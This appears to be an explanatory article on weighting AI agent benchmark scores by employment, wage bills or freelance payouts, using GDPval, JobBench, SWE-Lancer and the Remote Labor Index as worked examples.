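# Weighting AI agent benchmarks by wages, employment and task payouts

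## How results from many occupations become one score

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools, that works through a task in steps. At each step, it reads the state of a web browser, file system or other environment, takes an action, and reads what changed. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for such programs, plus a rule for grading their output. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) applied roughly this definition in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, where they collected 43 benchmarks related to human work, containing 72,342 tasks.

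Many of these benchmarks cover a single kind of work, most often programming, and for those the percentage of tasks an agent completes is a good summary. Benchmarks that span several occupational domains (groups of jobs or kinds of paid work, such as legal work or software development) are harder to summarize because agents perform very unevenly across domains. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. Their best agent, Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model, scored 83 out of 100 on procurement and 36 on human resources. To give that agent a single score, someone has to decide how much weight procurement gets relative to human resources.

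Benchmark designers have four main ways to decide how much each result counts towards the overall score. They can use labour statistics, giving a domain more weight if it employs more people or accounts for more of the country's wages. They can weight each piece of work by the price clients paid freelancers for it. They can weight everything equally. Or they can consider how AI could cause a catastrophe and put the weight on the abilities it would need to do so.

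### The formula and its default

All four fit one formula. Give each domain a weight w, and write s for the agent's success rate there:

```
score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ
where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1
```

A weight is the share of the final score that one domain determines. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same expression and notes that a benchmark only estimates the true success rates, using a limited number of tasks.

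Many benchmark reports give only the percentage of tasks completed and mention no weights, but that percentage still weights each occupation by its number of tasks. If a benchmark has N tasks and n of them come from legal work, each task contributes 1/N to the average, so legal work has a weight of n/N. With 70 coding tasks and 30 legal ones, coding has a weight of 0.7, whether or not anybody believes that coding matters more than twice as much as law. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, is unusually open about this. It gives every query equal weight and notes that each type of task therefore counts in proportion to its number of queries.

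Task counts tend to reflect what is convenient to test. Wang and colleagues suspect that most of the effort goes to domains with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the benchmark examples they mapped, and architecture and engineering 0.7%, although they class about 70% of the work in each as digital. Near-duplicate tasks further distort the score. If a designer adds ten slight variations on one task, an agent that is good at that task gets credit for each variation. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) describes a method for making similar tasks share their weight and notes that designers who set explicit weights usually pick them arbitrarily.

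"Equal weighting" is ambiguous too, because it can mean that every task counts the same or that every occupation does. The two methods weight tasks differently when domains have different numbers of tasks. Lu and colleagues average the tasks within each of six domains and then average the six results. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so one résumé-screening task affects the overall score about twice as much as one procurement task. Their best agent scores 64.4 by this method and 66.8 when the same results are averaged over all 94 tasks. They also estimate what it would cost to have professionals do the work. By that measure, the agent completes $110,000–165,000 of work out of a possible $154,000–231,000, or about 71%.

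### Choosing the tasks and averaging the results

Benchmark designers can use wages, employment or prices to choose which occupations or tasks to include (selection weighting) and to weight the results when averaging them (score weighting). Designers often do only the first, but a reader who sees "total wages" in a benchmark's description can easily assume they did both.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chose occupations by total wages but collected the same number of tasks for each. *JobBench* (2026) covers 35 occupations that combine high economic exposure with a strong wish among workers to hand their tasks to AI. Its designers object to choosing occupations by economic value alone, so they added the workers' wishes.

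Selecting occupations is a crude way of weighting the score. Occupations outside the benchmark get a weight of zero, and the weight of each one inside depends on its number of tasks. An occupation that barely qualified can therefore count as much as one with ten times its wages. A designer could avoid this by drawing tasks in proportion to wages, so that the plain average over tasks would match the wage-weighted score, apart from sampling noise.

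Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) uses money in the averaging itself, weighting results from four sectors by each one's share of US GDP. Finance gets 52%, coding 37%, legal work 8% and tax 3%.

On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 70.1%, and Gemini 4 Neon had 69.2%. If the four sectors counted equally, Neon would lead with 59.5% and Fable would drop to 52.3%. Fable would fall from first to eighth among the fifteen models for which Vals AI shows component scores. It gets 32% on tax and 5% on one of the two legal benchmarks, but these low scores have little effect on its total under GDP weights. Vals AI calls the scheme a "vast oversimplification". GDP shares also differ from wage shares because they include profits and are measured by industry, and each industry employs people in many occupations.

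Designers can also report several scores. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, reports three totals. One adds up the unweighted task scores, one weights each score by the hours a person would need for the task, and one weights it by the task's estimated price. Dividing the price-weighted total by the combined price of all the tasks gives a weighted average of the kind above. Computing the extra scores takes almost no work once the runs are done.

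### Where the weights come from

Weights based on labour statistics usually come from two American sources. One is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The current release has 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for an accountant, and it rates tasks by importance and frequency.

Headcounts and pay come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every year for about 830 occupations. The latest edition, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), covers 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, with mean pay of $69,770.

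Benchmark tasks and OEWS data are easy to join because both use the Standard Occupational Classification, the government's system of job codes. Lu and colleagues file their app-building tasks under 15-1252, the code for software developers, and OEWS lists the number of developers and their pay under the same code. Multiplying those two figures gives the occupation's wage bill, and dividing that by the wage bill of all occupations gives its wage-bill share. Management occupations, for instance, account for 7.2% of jobs and 14.9% of wages, but 1.4% of the benchmark examples in Wang and colleagues' collection.

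Multiplying employment by annual pay gives only a rough estimate of an occupation's wage bill. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, the employment figures count both part-time and full-time jobs, while annual pay is normally hourly pay times 2,080 hours. This overstates the wage bill where part-time work is common. Wang and colleagues use median pay instead of mean pay, which understates the wage bill where a few people earn far more than the rest.

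Deciding which occupation code a benchmark task belongs to is harder. Wang and colleagues used a language model to do the mapping, and 77.1% of examples fitted more than one domain. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, matched each task to an occupation group by keywords and attached a low-confidence label to generic chores such as managing and formatting files, which could belong to several occupations. Under wage weighting, the same spreadsheet chore can carry a different weight if it is classed as management rather than clerical work.

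Weights within an occupation seem to matter much less. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) calculates an index of how feasible it is to train AI on each occupation's tasks, both with and without weighting tasks by importance. The two versions correlate at 0.9995. The index measures exposure rather than what agents achieved, so this is only suggestive. But there is reason to expect something similar elsewhere, because importance ratings run from 1 to 5, so no task can outweigh another by more than a factor of five. Wage bills have no such limit, and in the OEWS figures the total wages of general and operations managers are about 900 times those of gambling managers.

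Freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, sort work into their own categories to help clients find freelancers. Anyone comparing freelance prices with official statistics must first translate these categories into occupation codes. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes two benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index, that consist of real jobs from this kind of market.

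All of these sources have large gaps. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the estimates exclude the self-employed, owners and partners of unincorporated firms, household workers, unpaid family workers, most of farming, and the military. The data can therefore include a law firm's associates but not its partners. Most freelancers are also missing, so wage data and freelance prices describe largely different people. The wage figures also omit overtime, benefits and some bonuses.

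Unpaid work gets no weight under any money-based scheme. Looking after one's own child at home, for example, adds nothing to employment or wage figures, and no client pays for it.

These scores also mostly leave out work outside the United States. Freelance platforms are more international than the American databases, but they only cover work that people buy online, job by job. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far workers could delegate their tasks to agents, uses the international job classification, ISCO-08, while many comparable measures use American codes, but its task descriptions still come from O*NET, an American database.

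### One agent, three scores

Take an economy with three occupations, and one agent whose success rates we know exactly.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean pay | Wage bill | Agent's success rate | Employment share | Wage-bill share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $150,000 | $15 million | 60% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| B | 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 million | 10% | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| C | 400 | $100,000 | $40 million | 30% | 26.7% | 38.1% |

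The three scores are:

```
employment:  (100 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.3) / 1,500  =  18.7%
wage bill:   (15 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.3) / 105         =  24.8%
equal:       (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3                          =  33.3%
```

These lines describe the same agent and differ only in how they weight occupations. If you pick a worker at random and give the agent a task from that person's occupation, it succeeds 18.7% of the time. This score is useful for estimating how many people have jobs like the ones the agent can do. Picking a random dollar of pay instead of a random worker raises the success rate to 24.8%, because the agent is better at high-paying occupations. The equal-weight score is the success rate for a random occupation, so it measures how broad the agent's competence is and ignores how many people work in each job.

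The middle figure does not mean that the agent could take over 24.8% of wages. That would require the benchmark's tasks to be a fair sample of everything people in each occupation are paid to do, and even then somebody would have to find and fix the failures.

If the designers had happened to collect 70 tasks from A, 10 from B and 20 from C, and had reported the unweighted percentage of tasks completed, the agent would have scored 49%. That figure is the chance that the agent completes a task picked at random from this collection, and it doesn't correspond to any obvious economic quantity.

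The weights also determine how much an improvement in one occupation raises the overall score. If the agent improves by 30 points on occupation A, its equal-weight score rises by 10 points, its wage-bill score by 4.3 and its employment score by 2. The same improvement on B raises these scores by 10, 14.3 and 20 points. A developer who wants to raise the employment score should therefore work on B, but the equal-weight score gives no reason to prefer either occupation.

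Even people asking the same question may choose different weights, partly because they disagree about whether wages and prices measure difficulty or economic value. A client might pay more for one job than another because the job is harder, because the result is worth more, or because few people are available to do it, and a weighted score means something different in each case.

The other dispute is about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot restore it. A dollar-weighted score, one in which tasks or domains count in proportion to wages or payouts, might give some warning of this, since an agent that can do a large share of well-paid work is presumably capable. But it might give almost no warning if employers and clients rarely pay for the abilities that matter for escaping human control.

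## The case for weighting by employment and wages

Developers who want a higher benchmark score will train their agents on similar tasks, so if most benchmarks test programming, agents will probably improve fastest at programming. On their project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, Wang and colleagues warn that gains on a narrow slice of tasks may not bring productivity gains across the labour market. People who share this worry think a benchmark of work should resemble the work people do.

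Employment and wage figures give "resemble" an exact meaning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them every year, using a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. They cover the whole American labour market except most farms, private households and the self-employed. Designers who use these figures don't have to decide how much law matters compared with nursing, and they can't adjust the weights to favour a particular model. Anyone who distrusts the weights can recalculate them from the published tables.

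The figures also change slowly because each edition pools three years of survey responses, which helps keep scores comparable from year to year. But if AI were quickly shrinking an occupation, that occupation would keep much of its old weight for a while.

OpenAI wanted to tie its GDPval benchmark to the economy as a whole. It chose the name because its researchers started from gross domestic product "as a key economic indicator", according to *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues add that economists usually track the effects of AI through adoption, usage and growth, but these figures arrive late, since technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. Testing agents directly on paid work could show what they can do before employers have reorganized around them. But the results give a useful early picture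 of the economy only if the tested work is a fair sample of it.

### Counting people or counting money

Employment shares and wage-bill shares come from the same tables but can give very different weights. In May 2025 the United States had 3.9 million fast food and counter workers and 670,570 computer and information systems managers. The two groups earn about the same in total, roughly $125 billion a year for the fast food workers and $129 billion for the managers. Employment weighting would therefore give fast food nearly six times the weight of computer management, while wage-bill weighting would treat them as about equal.

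The table shows the difference for some larger groups, calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025. The last two rows use rounded headcounts.

| Occupations | Employment share | Wage-bill share |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | 2.6% |
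| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 2.5% | 1.2% |

An official planning retraining programmes would want a benchmark weighted by employment, while an investor estimating how much of employers' labour spending agents could compete for would want one weighted by the wage bill. An agent that is good at management tasks and poor at everything else would score about twice as high with wage-bill weights as with employment weights.

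### What the existing benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues measured how far existing benchmarks are from both distributions. They included any agent benchmark with at least some tasks that correspond to real work. The collection ranges from ColBench, a software benchmark with 20,020 tasks, to nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index.

They then sorted the tasks using two classifications based on O*NET. One has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which branch into occupations and then into individual tasks. The other has 41 skills, such as getting information. For each benchmark task, they gave GPT-5 the instructions and the full classification and asked it to list every branch that applied. A request to correct a company's accounts might go under business and finance, then accountants, then "prepare adjusting journal entries".

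Running the model on all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive, so the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. Most of the large benchmarks ended up with about 300 each, so WorkArena, which has 16,833 office tasks, counts for less than OSWorld, which contributed 390 of its 418. This sampling method also affects how the benchmarks are weighted, and a different one would have changed the percentages.

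For each domain d, they compared three quantities:

```
benchmark effort(d) = number of benchmark examples mapped to d
employment(d)       = sum of employment(o) over all occupations o in d
capital(d)          = sum of median pay(o) × employment(o) over all o in d
```

"Capital" here means the wage bill, based on median pay. For skills, each occupation's figures are also multiplied by O*NET's rating of the skill's importance to that job.

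Their results depend on whether GPT-5 sorted the tasks correctly. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. Wang and colleagues then had people check a sample, but they describe the check in two ways. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, with 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. In both versions, people judged the model's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which probably raised the agreement rates.

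Many of the remaining disagreements came from vague tasks. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because somebody has to program it. Misclassifying tasks like this affects the main result, since it moves them into or out of computing.

Wang and colleagues also needed to allow for work that an agent on a computer can't do. They asked a Claude model to label every O*NET task as digital or physical, calculated the proportion of digital tasks in each occupation, and multiplied employment and wages by it:

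```
digital employment(d) = sum of digital share(o) × employment(o) over all o in d
```

If an occupation has 1,000 workers and seven of its ten tasks are digital, it counts as 700 workers. The correction is rough because it counts tasks, not hours. Someone who spends most of the day on one physical task and a few minutes on each of nine computer tasks would count as 90% digital.

With these measures, Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks cluster in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, which they put at 7.6% of US employment. Management is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but they make up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. These shares are out of 19,179 examples, a total that presumably counts a task once for each domain it fits. A shortage of computer-based work therefore can't explain why so few benchmarks cover these two fields. Altogether, the benchmarks cover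 56.5% of the domain classification, which matches 13 of the 23 job families.

The skills tested are just as lopsided. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmark examples but make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after adjusting for importance. Few benchmarks test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

One defence of the focus on programming is that software can do tasks in many other fields, so an agent that writes good code may be useful well outside computing. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to each field. They recommend building benchmarks for neglected fields where people already work digitally, with management and law as their main examples. This is selection weighting, and they don't calculate a weighted score for any agent.

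### Checking the 7.6% figure

The figure of 7.6% for computing looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,260,110 people in computer and mathematical occupations in May 2025, or 3.4% of 155,495,730 workers. The share was the same in May 2024, the year of the data Wang and colleagues used. Computing's share of the wage bill is also below 7.6%, at about 5.8%.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have reported computing's share of digital employment. If nearly all computing work is digital and a little under half of all work is, the 3.4% of workers in computing would do about 7.6% of digital work. Double counting could also contribute, because O*NET divides some occupations more finely than the employment tables do. Patwardhan and colleagues give the example of information security engineers and penetration testers, who both fall under "computer occupations,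 all other". That category has a single headcount of 435,370, and assigning it to both occupations would count the same people twice.

The lower figure strengthens their argument, because 96.6% of employees then work outside computing, compared with the 92.4% on the project's website. But the error would change a weighted score. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of computing tasks and 20% of everything else. Its employment-weighted score is 22.0% if computing gets a weight of 3.4%, and 24.6% if it gets 7.6%. Mistakes like this are easy to find because the statistics are public.

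### How GDPval chose its occupations

GDPval is the best-known attempt to build a benchmark from these statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Real estate was the largest, at 13.8%, and the nine together made up about 76%. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. They then selected the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail, where they selected four, for a total of 44. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of all wages in the employment tables.

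To decide whether an occupation was predominantly digital, they asked GPT-4o to label each of its O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. They weighted each task by the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. For example, if an occupation has two digital tasks with average ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 and one physical task rated 0.6, its digital share is 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%, so it qualifies.

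The correction that Wang and colleagues use counts an occupation that is 55% digital for 55% of its workers. GDPval instead uses a threshold, which excludes that occupation entirely. Under the same threshold, an occupation that is 65% digital counts in full, including its physical tasks, when designers compare total wages.

Giving each sector the same number of places also makes the selection match the wage bill less closely. The five real estate occupations earn about 2% of the $3 trillion and the five in professional services about 25%, but each group makes up 11% of the benchmark. Real estate qualifies because it accounts for so much of GDP, even though its digital occupations have modest wage bills. The list includes concierges, whose total pay is $1.8 billion, but not management analysts, who earned about $102 billion in May 2025. Management analysts were probably left out because larger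 occupations had already filled the places for professional services.

### GDPval's results

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations by wages but gave each one the same number of tasks, with 30 in the full benchmark of 1,320 and five in a public set of 220. Their reported results come from the public set. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the agent's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

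The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the agent wins or ties. The public leaderboard also shows a wins-only version, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results. Both versions use the same weights. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at every task and three grades for every attempt, so each task determines 1/220 of the score and each occupation 1/44. They also estimated a dollar value for each task, but the score doesn't use it.

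| Occupation | Total wages | Weight in the win rate | Weight by wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.2 billion | 2.3% | 16% |
| Registered nurses | $323.1 billion | 2.3% | 11% |
| Software developers | $239.2 billion | 2.3% | 8% |
| Concierges | $1.8 billion | 2.3% | 0.06% |

General managers as a group earn 265 times as much as concierges, but the two occupations count equally in the score. Equal weighting has a practical advantage, because with wage-bill weights the five management tasks in the public set would make up about a sixth of the score, and one badly written task could noticeably change the result. Still, with equal weights, a win rate of 50% covers half of the comparisons, which may account for far more or less than half of the wages.

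In the first GDPval results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% wins or ties. The calculations of how much time and money a model could save used win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, an older model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GDPval was missing from the result tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model.

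Most current comparisons are between models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks, gives each model a command line and a web browser, and compares the models' outputs in pairs. It turns the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with a reference model fixed at 1600. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model. The rating doesn't measure how often it would beat a professional.

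### Low-paid and physical work

Wage-bill weighting gives a paediatric surgeon earning $502,050 a year the same weight as about sixteen fast food workers earning $32,150 each. Anyone who thinks each worker should matter equally will object. The natural reply is that the wage bill measures money, so people who care about the number of workers affected should use employment weights.

Switching to employment weights doesn't help much in practice, though, because many of the largest low-paid occupations involve physical work. The three biggest occupations in the country are home health and personal care aides, retail salespersons, and fast food and counter workers. About 12 million people have these jobs, but none are among GDPval's 44 occupations, so they get no weight whether designers weight by employment or wages.

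Physical work makes up a large part of the labour market. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, transport, food preparation, production, healthcare support, construction, repair and cleaning made up 39% of employment in May 2024. Some tasks in these groups are digital, and the other groups also include plenty of physical work.

Designers of computer-based benchmarks can reasonably limit them to digital work, because giving agents zero on every construction task would lower all the scores without revealing anything about the agents. But the designers should report the share of all work that is digital alongside the success rate. If an agent succeeds at 80% of digital work, and 45% of all work is digital, it can do about 36% of all work. Readers who see only the 80% may overestimate how much work the agent can do. The digital-task correction provides a rough estimate of the digital share.

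Testing physical work directly is harder. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks for it, but they found that many robotics tests cover only basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which are too small to match to an occupational task. Others show the robot a picture of the goal instead of giving written instructions, so the researchers couldn't map them with the same method.

The digital threshold can also include physical work by mistake. Registered nurses passed GDPval's 60% test, as did supervisors of police and detectives. A nurse's records and care plans are digital, but a benchmark that weights nurses by their full $323 billion in pay would treat performance on that paperwork as a measure of bedside care too.

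### Occupations are made of many tasks

The problem in the nursing example is a general one, because labour statistics measure employment and pay by occupation, while agents attempt individual tasks that may not represent the rest of the job.

GDPval's public set includes 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for its occupations, or about 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal information or communication between people. This probably removes much of what managers do, so weighting by wages would emphasize most one of the occupations that the tasks cover least well.

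The tasks also come with unusually clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Workers often have to find that information themselves, and they are paid for the time it takes.

Defenders of labour-market weighting can answer that a benchmark needs only a representative sample of tasks. GDPval asked professionals to match each task to O*NET's list for their occupation, and the full set covers most of the broad work activities in each occupation. Professionals also rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 for how well they represented the work. This rating is good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic, but weaker evidence about the set as a whole, because thirty realistic reports can still leave out negotiations and meetings.

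The poll comparison would hold if designers drew tasks at random from everything people do in a job. O*NET's frequency ratings can help, but they don't record how many hours or dollars go to each task, so nobody can divide an occupation's wage bill precisely among its tasks. For now, wage weights are fairly reliable for deciding how much nursing should count relative to law, but much less reliable for estimating what share of a nurse's pay goes to the tasks an agent completes.

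### Work that people want to hand over

*JobBench*, from May 2026, challenges the idea of choosing work by its economic value. It argues that benchmarks such as GDPval tell "a replacement story" because they ask which valuable products an agent can now make without the professional. It favors measuring whether agents can take over the parts of a job that people want to give up.

The designers looked for those parts using WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O*NET duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do them. They kept occupations with an average above 3 and ranked them by total wages. They then looked for duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into computer tasks with checkable results. The benchmark has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

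This changes the content of the tasks, for example those for reporters. The duty reporters most wanted to hand over was checking facts against reference material. In one GDPval task, the agent edits a story from sources somebody has already assembled. In the corresponding *JobBench* task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, finds where pollution exceeded the limits, and identifies the communities most at risk.

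In the first *JobBench* results, Claude Opus 4.7 led the main set with 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7%. Both had scored above 80% on GDPval, but the percentages aren't comparable. GDPval's graders judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The *JobBench* grader, a language model, checks a series of linked requirements and gives no credit for a series if the agent fails any part of it.

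Management was the weakest of the seven reported categories for both models, at 38.8% for Opus 4.7 and 30.5% for GPT-5.5. Like GDPval, *JobBench* weights its tasks equally. Since management accounts for a larger share of wages than of these tasks, weighting by wage bill would probably lower both models' overall scores.

*JobBench* also uses wages to rank occupations, so it disagrees with GDPval less than the talk of replacement suggests. Before and after that ranking, it filters by what surveyed workers would like AI to do, but it's unclear whether this protects anyone's job. Workers may be glad to hand over fact-checking, but employers decide what happens to the time saved. If fact-checking takes up a third of the week, they may hire fewer workers.

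The strength of the objection depends on what the benchmark is for. A benchmark meant to give early warning of job losses should include the work that employers spend the most on, especially if workers don't want to give it up, because unwanted automation includes some of the cases that matter most. But developers also use benchmarks as targets, so the choice of tasks affects which kinds of automation arrive first. The survey gives developers a reason to start with fact-checking, even if writing the story accounts for more of a reporter's pay.

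## The case for weighting by what clients paid

Clients and freelancers agree on a price for each piece of work, so there is no need to divide an occupation's wage bill among its tasks. If a client pays $200 for a floor plan, nobody has to assume that an hour spent drawing floor plans is worth the same as every other hour an architect works.

Weighting tasks by wages assumes that an hour of a worker's time has the same value whatever the task. A salaried developer earns the same per hour for renaming a button as for repairing a payment system, so wage data provide no basis for weighting an hour of one differently from an hour of the other. Clients who buy those jobs separately can pay different prices for them. A payout (the price a client paid for a specific piece of work) also covers the whole job, so a long job usually counts for more than a short one.

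Freelance jobs also make convenient tests. Scale AI, which helped build one of the benchmarks described below, chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. An agent can get the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and judges can compare its work with something a client accepted. Grading each job as complete or incomplete resembles a fixed-price contract, under which the client pays for finished work.

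The score is then a simple fraction:

```
dollar-weighted score = payouts of the tasks completed / payouts of all tasks
```

An agent that scores 40% could do work that accounts for 40% of what these clients paid, but it wouldn't necessarily earn that much. The score is based on what people charged before agents could compete with them. If agents could do a $200 job for $5, clients would soon stop offering $200.

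### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, is the clearest example of payout weighting. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. One $1,000 job was to fix avatar images that differed from page to page. The Decoder, a news site, describes jobs ranging from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. A $32,000 feature makes up 3.2% of the total payout and counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes.

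OpenAI (2025) describes two kinds of task in its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. In a coding task, the agent gets a description of the problem and the software as it was before the freelancer fixed it, and has to write the fix. Professional engineers wrote tests that operate the finished program as a user would, and reviewers checked each set of tests three times. For the avatar job, the tests log in, upload profile pictures and view them from other accounts. The agent can't see the tests while it works.

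In a manager task, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for solving the same problem and picks one. It succeeds if it picks the proposal recorded as correct. The value of each task, of either kind, is the amount paid to the freelancer who completed the job.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first results, solving 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks. On Diamond, the public half of the benchmark, it "earned" $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or about 42%. On the full set it earned over $400,000.

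Those results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI kept using the benchmark for its own models, but it changed what it reported.

| Published | Model | Coding tasks | Manager tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 44.9% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | $56,375 | $14,250 |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | $66,000 | – |
| August 2025 | o3 | $86,000 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $112,000 | – |
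| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% | – |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which gives a dollar figure for the coding tasks in Diamond but not the total available, so a reader can't turn $112,000 into a percentage. Within a year, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) omitted dollar payouts, the benchmark's distinctive feature. It gives only percentages and doesn't specify whether they are of the tasks or of the money.

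Even so, agents clearly improved a lot. If the 2026 figures are shares of tasks, the success rate on coding roughly tripled in a year. Some of the gain may come from later models having trained on the Diamond tasks, which OpenAI published on GitHub. Scores also vary between runs, as OpenAI warned in April 2025. Its two figures for o4-mini differ by about $10,000, although different model versions or settings could explain part of that.

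### Paying an agent for choosing a proposal

The manager tasks weaken the claim that SWE-Lancer uses real prices. In these tasks, the agent only picks a proposal, but SWE-Lancer credits it with the amount the client paid the freelancer to build the solution.

Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a fix, and an engineer spends half an hour, which might cost $50, reading four proposals and choosing one. SWE-Lancer's scoring gives an agent the full $1,000 for making the same choice. Over many such tasks, an agent that chose at random would earn about a quarter of the money, while one that submitted random code would earn nothing.

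Choosing badly on a $1,000 fix may waste the whole $1,000, which is a good reason to give that choice more weight than a choice about a $50 fix. But it doesn't justify adding the two kinds of task together as if choosing a $1,000 fix were worth as much as building one. If the benchmark includes both the coding task and the choice for the same job, it also counts one payment twice.

This affects the comparison between models. In OpenAI's system card, o1 earned $137,125 on manager tasks alone, while o4-mini earned at most $70,625 on manager and coding tasks combined. So o1 beats o4-mini in total dollars even if it earned nothing on coding tasks. If choosing a proposal were worth 5% of the price of building it, o1's manager earnings would shrink to about $6,900, and the comparison would depend almost entirely on the coding tasks.

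The manager tasks test something useful. According to OpenAI, o4-mini often did badly on them because it misidentified the cause of the bug and picked a proposal that didn't fully fix it. But Discover Magazine's *Can AI coding systems earn USD1 million as freelancers* reports that models generally did better at choosing proposals than at writing the code, so crediting both at the full price of the job makes agents look closer to replacing freelancers than they were. The best solution is to report the two kinds of task separately. OpenAI's later announcements avoid the problem by leaving out the manager tasks.

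### The Remote Labor Index

SWE-Lancer covers only software. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mainly at Scale AI and the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to cover freelance work more broadly. Their benchmark has 240 projects in areas such as video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, games and data analysis. In one project, the agent has to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds from a few pictures. In another, it gets a scanned floor plan and photographs of a flat and has to redesign the bathroom and propose six furniture layouts.

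Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. The researchers removed those that didn't suit a standardized test, which left 43 according to the main text and 45 according to the appendix. They then advertised on Upwork for freelancers willing to sell examples of their past work, and collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. Checking and cleaning left 207 of these projects. Another 33 from rarer kinds of digital work brought the final set to 240, which covers 23 of the 64 categories.

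Each project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work and, usually, what it cost. The median cost is $200, but a few large projects, the most expensive at $22,500, raise the mean to $632.60. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work and $143,991.

Freelancers reported these costs themselves, and some are estimates rather than payments. Freelancers with no payment to report gave what they considered a fair price for recreating the work. Mazeika and colleagues don't say how many costs are estimates, but they say that clients paid for most of the projects. About 5% of projects have no cost, so they would get no weight in a dollar-weighted score.

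The freelance market determines which projects are in the benchmark, but the headline score weights them equally, regardless of cost. That score is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers report dollars earned as a secondary measure.

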